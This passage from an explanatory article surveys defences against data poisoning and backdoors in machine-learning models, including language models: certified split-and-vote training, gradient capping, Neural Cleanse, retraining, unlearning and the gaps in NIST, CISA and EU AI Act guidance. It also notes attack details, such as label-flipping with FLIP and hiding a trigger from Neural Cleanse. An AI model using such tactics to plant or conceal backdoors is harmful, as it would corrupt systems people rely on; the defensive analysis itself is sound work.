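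*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a general method for exact guarantees about ordinary training, without splitting the data or adding noise. Its usefulness will depend on how large a dataset it can handle. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that an earlier exact method using similar mathematics was practical for only a few hundred training examples. Gupta and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which is another reason to expect difficulty with large datasets.

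*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) also applied the split-and-vote approach to language models, reducing the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The formal guarantees are more modest, since one of the main results covers nine poisoned examples, far fewer than the 250 documents Souly's group used.

A cheaper approach limits how strongly each example can affect training. As Cinà and colleagues explain, poisoned examples often have unusually large gradients, so the training program can cap the size of every example's gradient. If the cap is C, then m poisoned examples in a batch of B can shift the model's parameters by at most

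ηmC / B

in a training step of size η. This can weaken an attack that relies on a few very influential examples. An attack like FLIP, which spreads its effect over hundreds of ordinary photographs, may stay under the cap.

### Testing and repairing a trained model

Tests on data from a separate source can reveal mistakes that the training labels share with the usual test labels. A company that trains a malware detector on antivirus verdicts could test it on files that its own analysts have run in a sandbox. If the antivirus engines wrongly pass a whole malware family, the test would reveal the detector's mistakes on that family. It probably would not reveal a backdoor, because files from a separate source are unlikely to contain the trigger either.

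Neural Cleanse, a method published in 2019, looks for the trigger in the model itself. As Cinà and colleagues describe it, the method searches for a change to images that makes the model label one class as another, such as dogs as parrots. In a model with a simple backdoor, a small sticker may be enough, while in a clean model the change usually has to cover most of the image. The defender needs the model's parameters and a few clean examples. An attacker who expects the method can make the trigger harder to reconstruct by also adding correctly labelled images that contain it.

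If the company learns of an attack, it can go back to an earlier version of the data and retrain. For example, suppose the malware company, which replaces 10,000 of its 80,000 files every week, discovers after four weekly updates that 800 poisoned files arrived in the first one. Going back would undo all four updates and discard 40,000 recent files to remove those 800. If the company had recorded which account each file came from, it could delete only the files from the accounts involved.

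Retraining works only if the company removes enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data can put the trigger back into the new model. If investigators found 1,000 of FLIP's 1,500 changed labels, 500 would remain, and Jha's group achieved an 87% success rate with 500 flips. The remaining labels might work less well, since the attacker chose them as part of a larger set, but the company couldn't count on that.

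Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model without retraining it. Most research on it concerns privacy, where the company knows exactly which data to remove. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for cases where the company has found only part of the poison. Their method lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.

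The evidence that unlearning reliably removes poison is weak. *MUBox* (2025) compares methods in the favourable case where the company has already identified all the poisoned data. The results still varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method maintained the model's accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and others, who concluded that unlearning cannot fully clean a poisoned model because traces of the attack remain in its features and decisions.

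Attackers can also target unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to be slow to unlearn, then ask the company to delete it. The company's computing costs rise, though the model can stay accurate.

Partition aggregation makes it easier to remove a known example completely, because the company has to retrain only the model that learned from it. After a large attack, however, the company may have to retrain almost every model. If 800 poisoned files are spread at random over 250 models, about 240 of the models will have learned from at least one.

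### What official guidance requires

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes poisoning attacks and possible defences, but it sets no requirements. CISA, the NSA and partner agencies give more practical advice in their joint guidance *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025. They recommend that organisations track where data comes from, verify it with hashes, sign trusted versions and control access. These measures help against tampering, but a company could follow them and still sign data whose labels were already wrong.

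Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 10 covers data preparation, including labelling, and requires training data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk, so a bank that uses a model to approve loans would normally have to comply, but a commercial malware detector probably would not.

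None of these three texts sets a testable standard for labelling, such as a maximum share of wrong labels, a number of labels to recheck or an attack that a model must withstand. OWASP noted a similar gap in international standards in the May 2024 version of its guide, where it said that the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality didn't mention ways to detect malicious changes. Banerjee and Aarne find no framework that defines security levels for protecting AI systems from tampering, and they want NIST to create voluntary ones with concrete technical guidance.

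The lack of a number matters most when an auditor has to judge whether a company has done enough. One bank might recheck 5,000 labels a year and another 50, and Article 10 contains no figure the auditor can measure either against.
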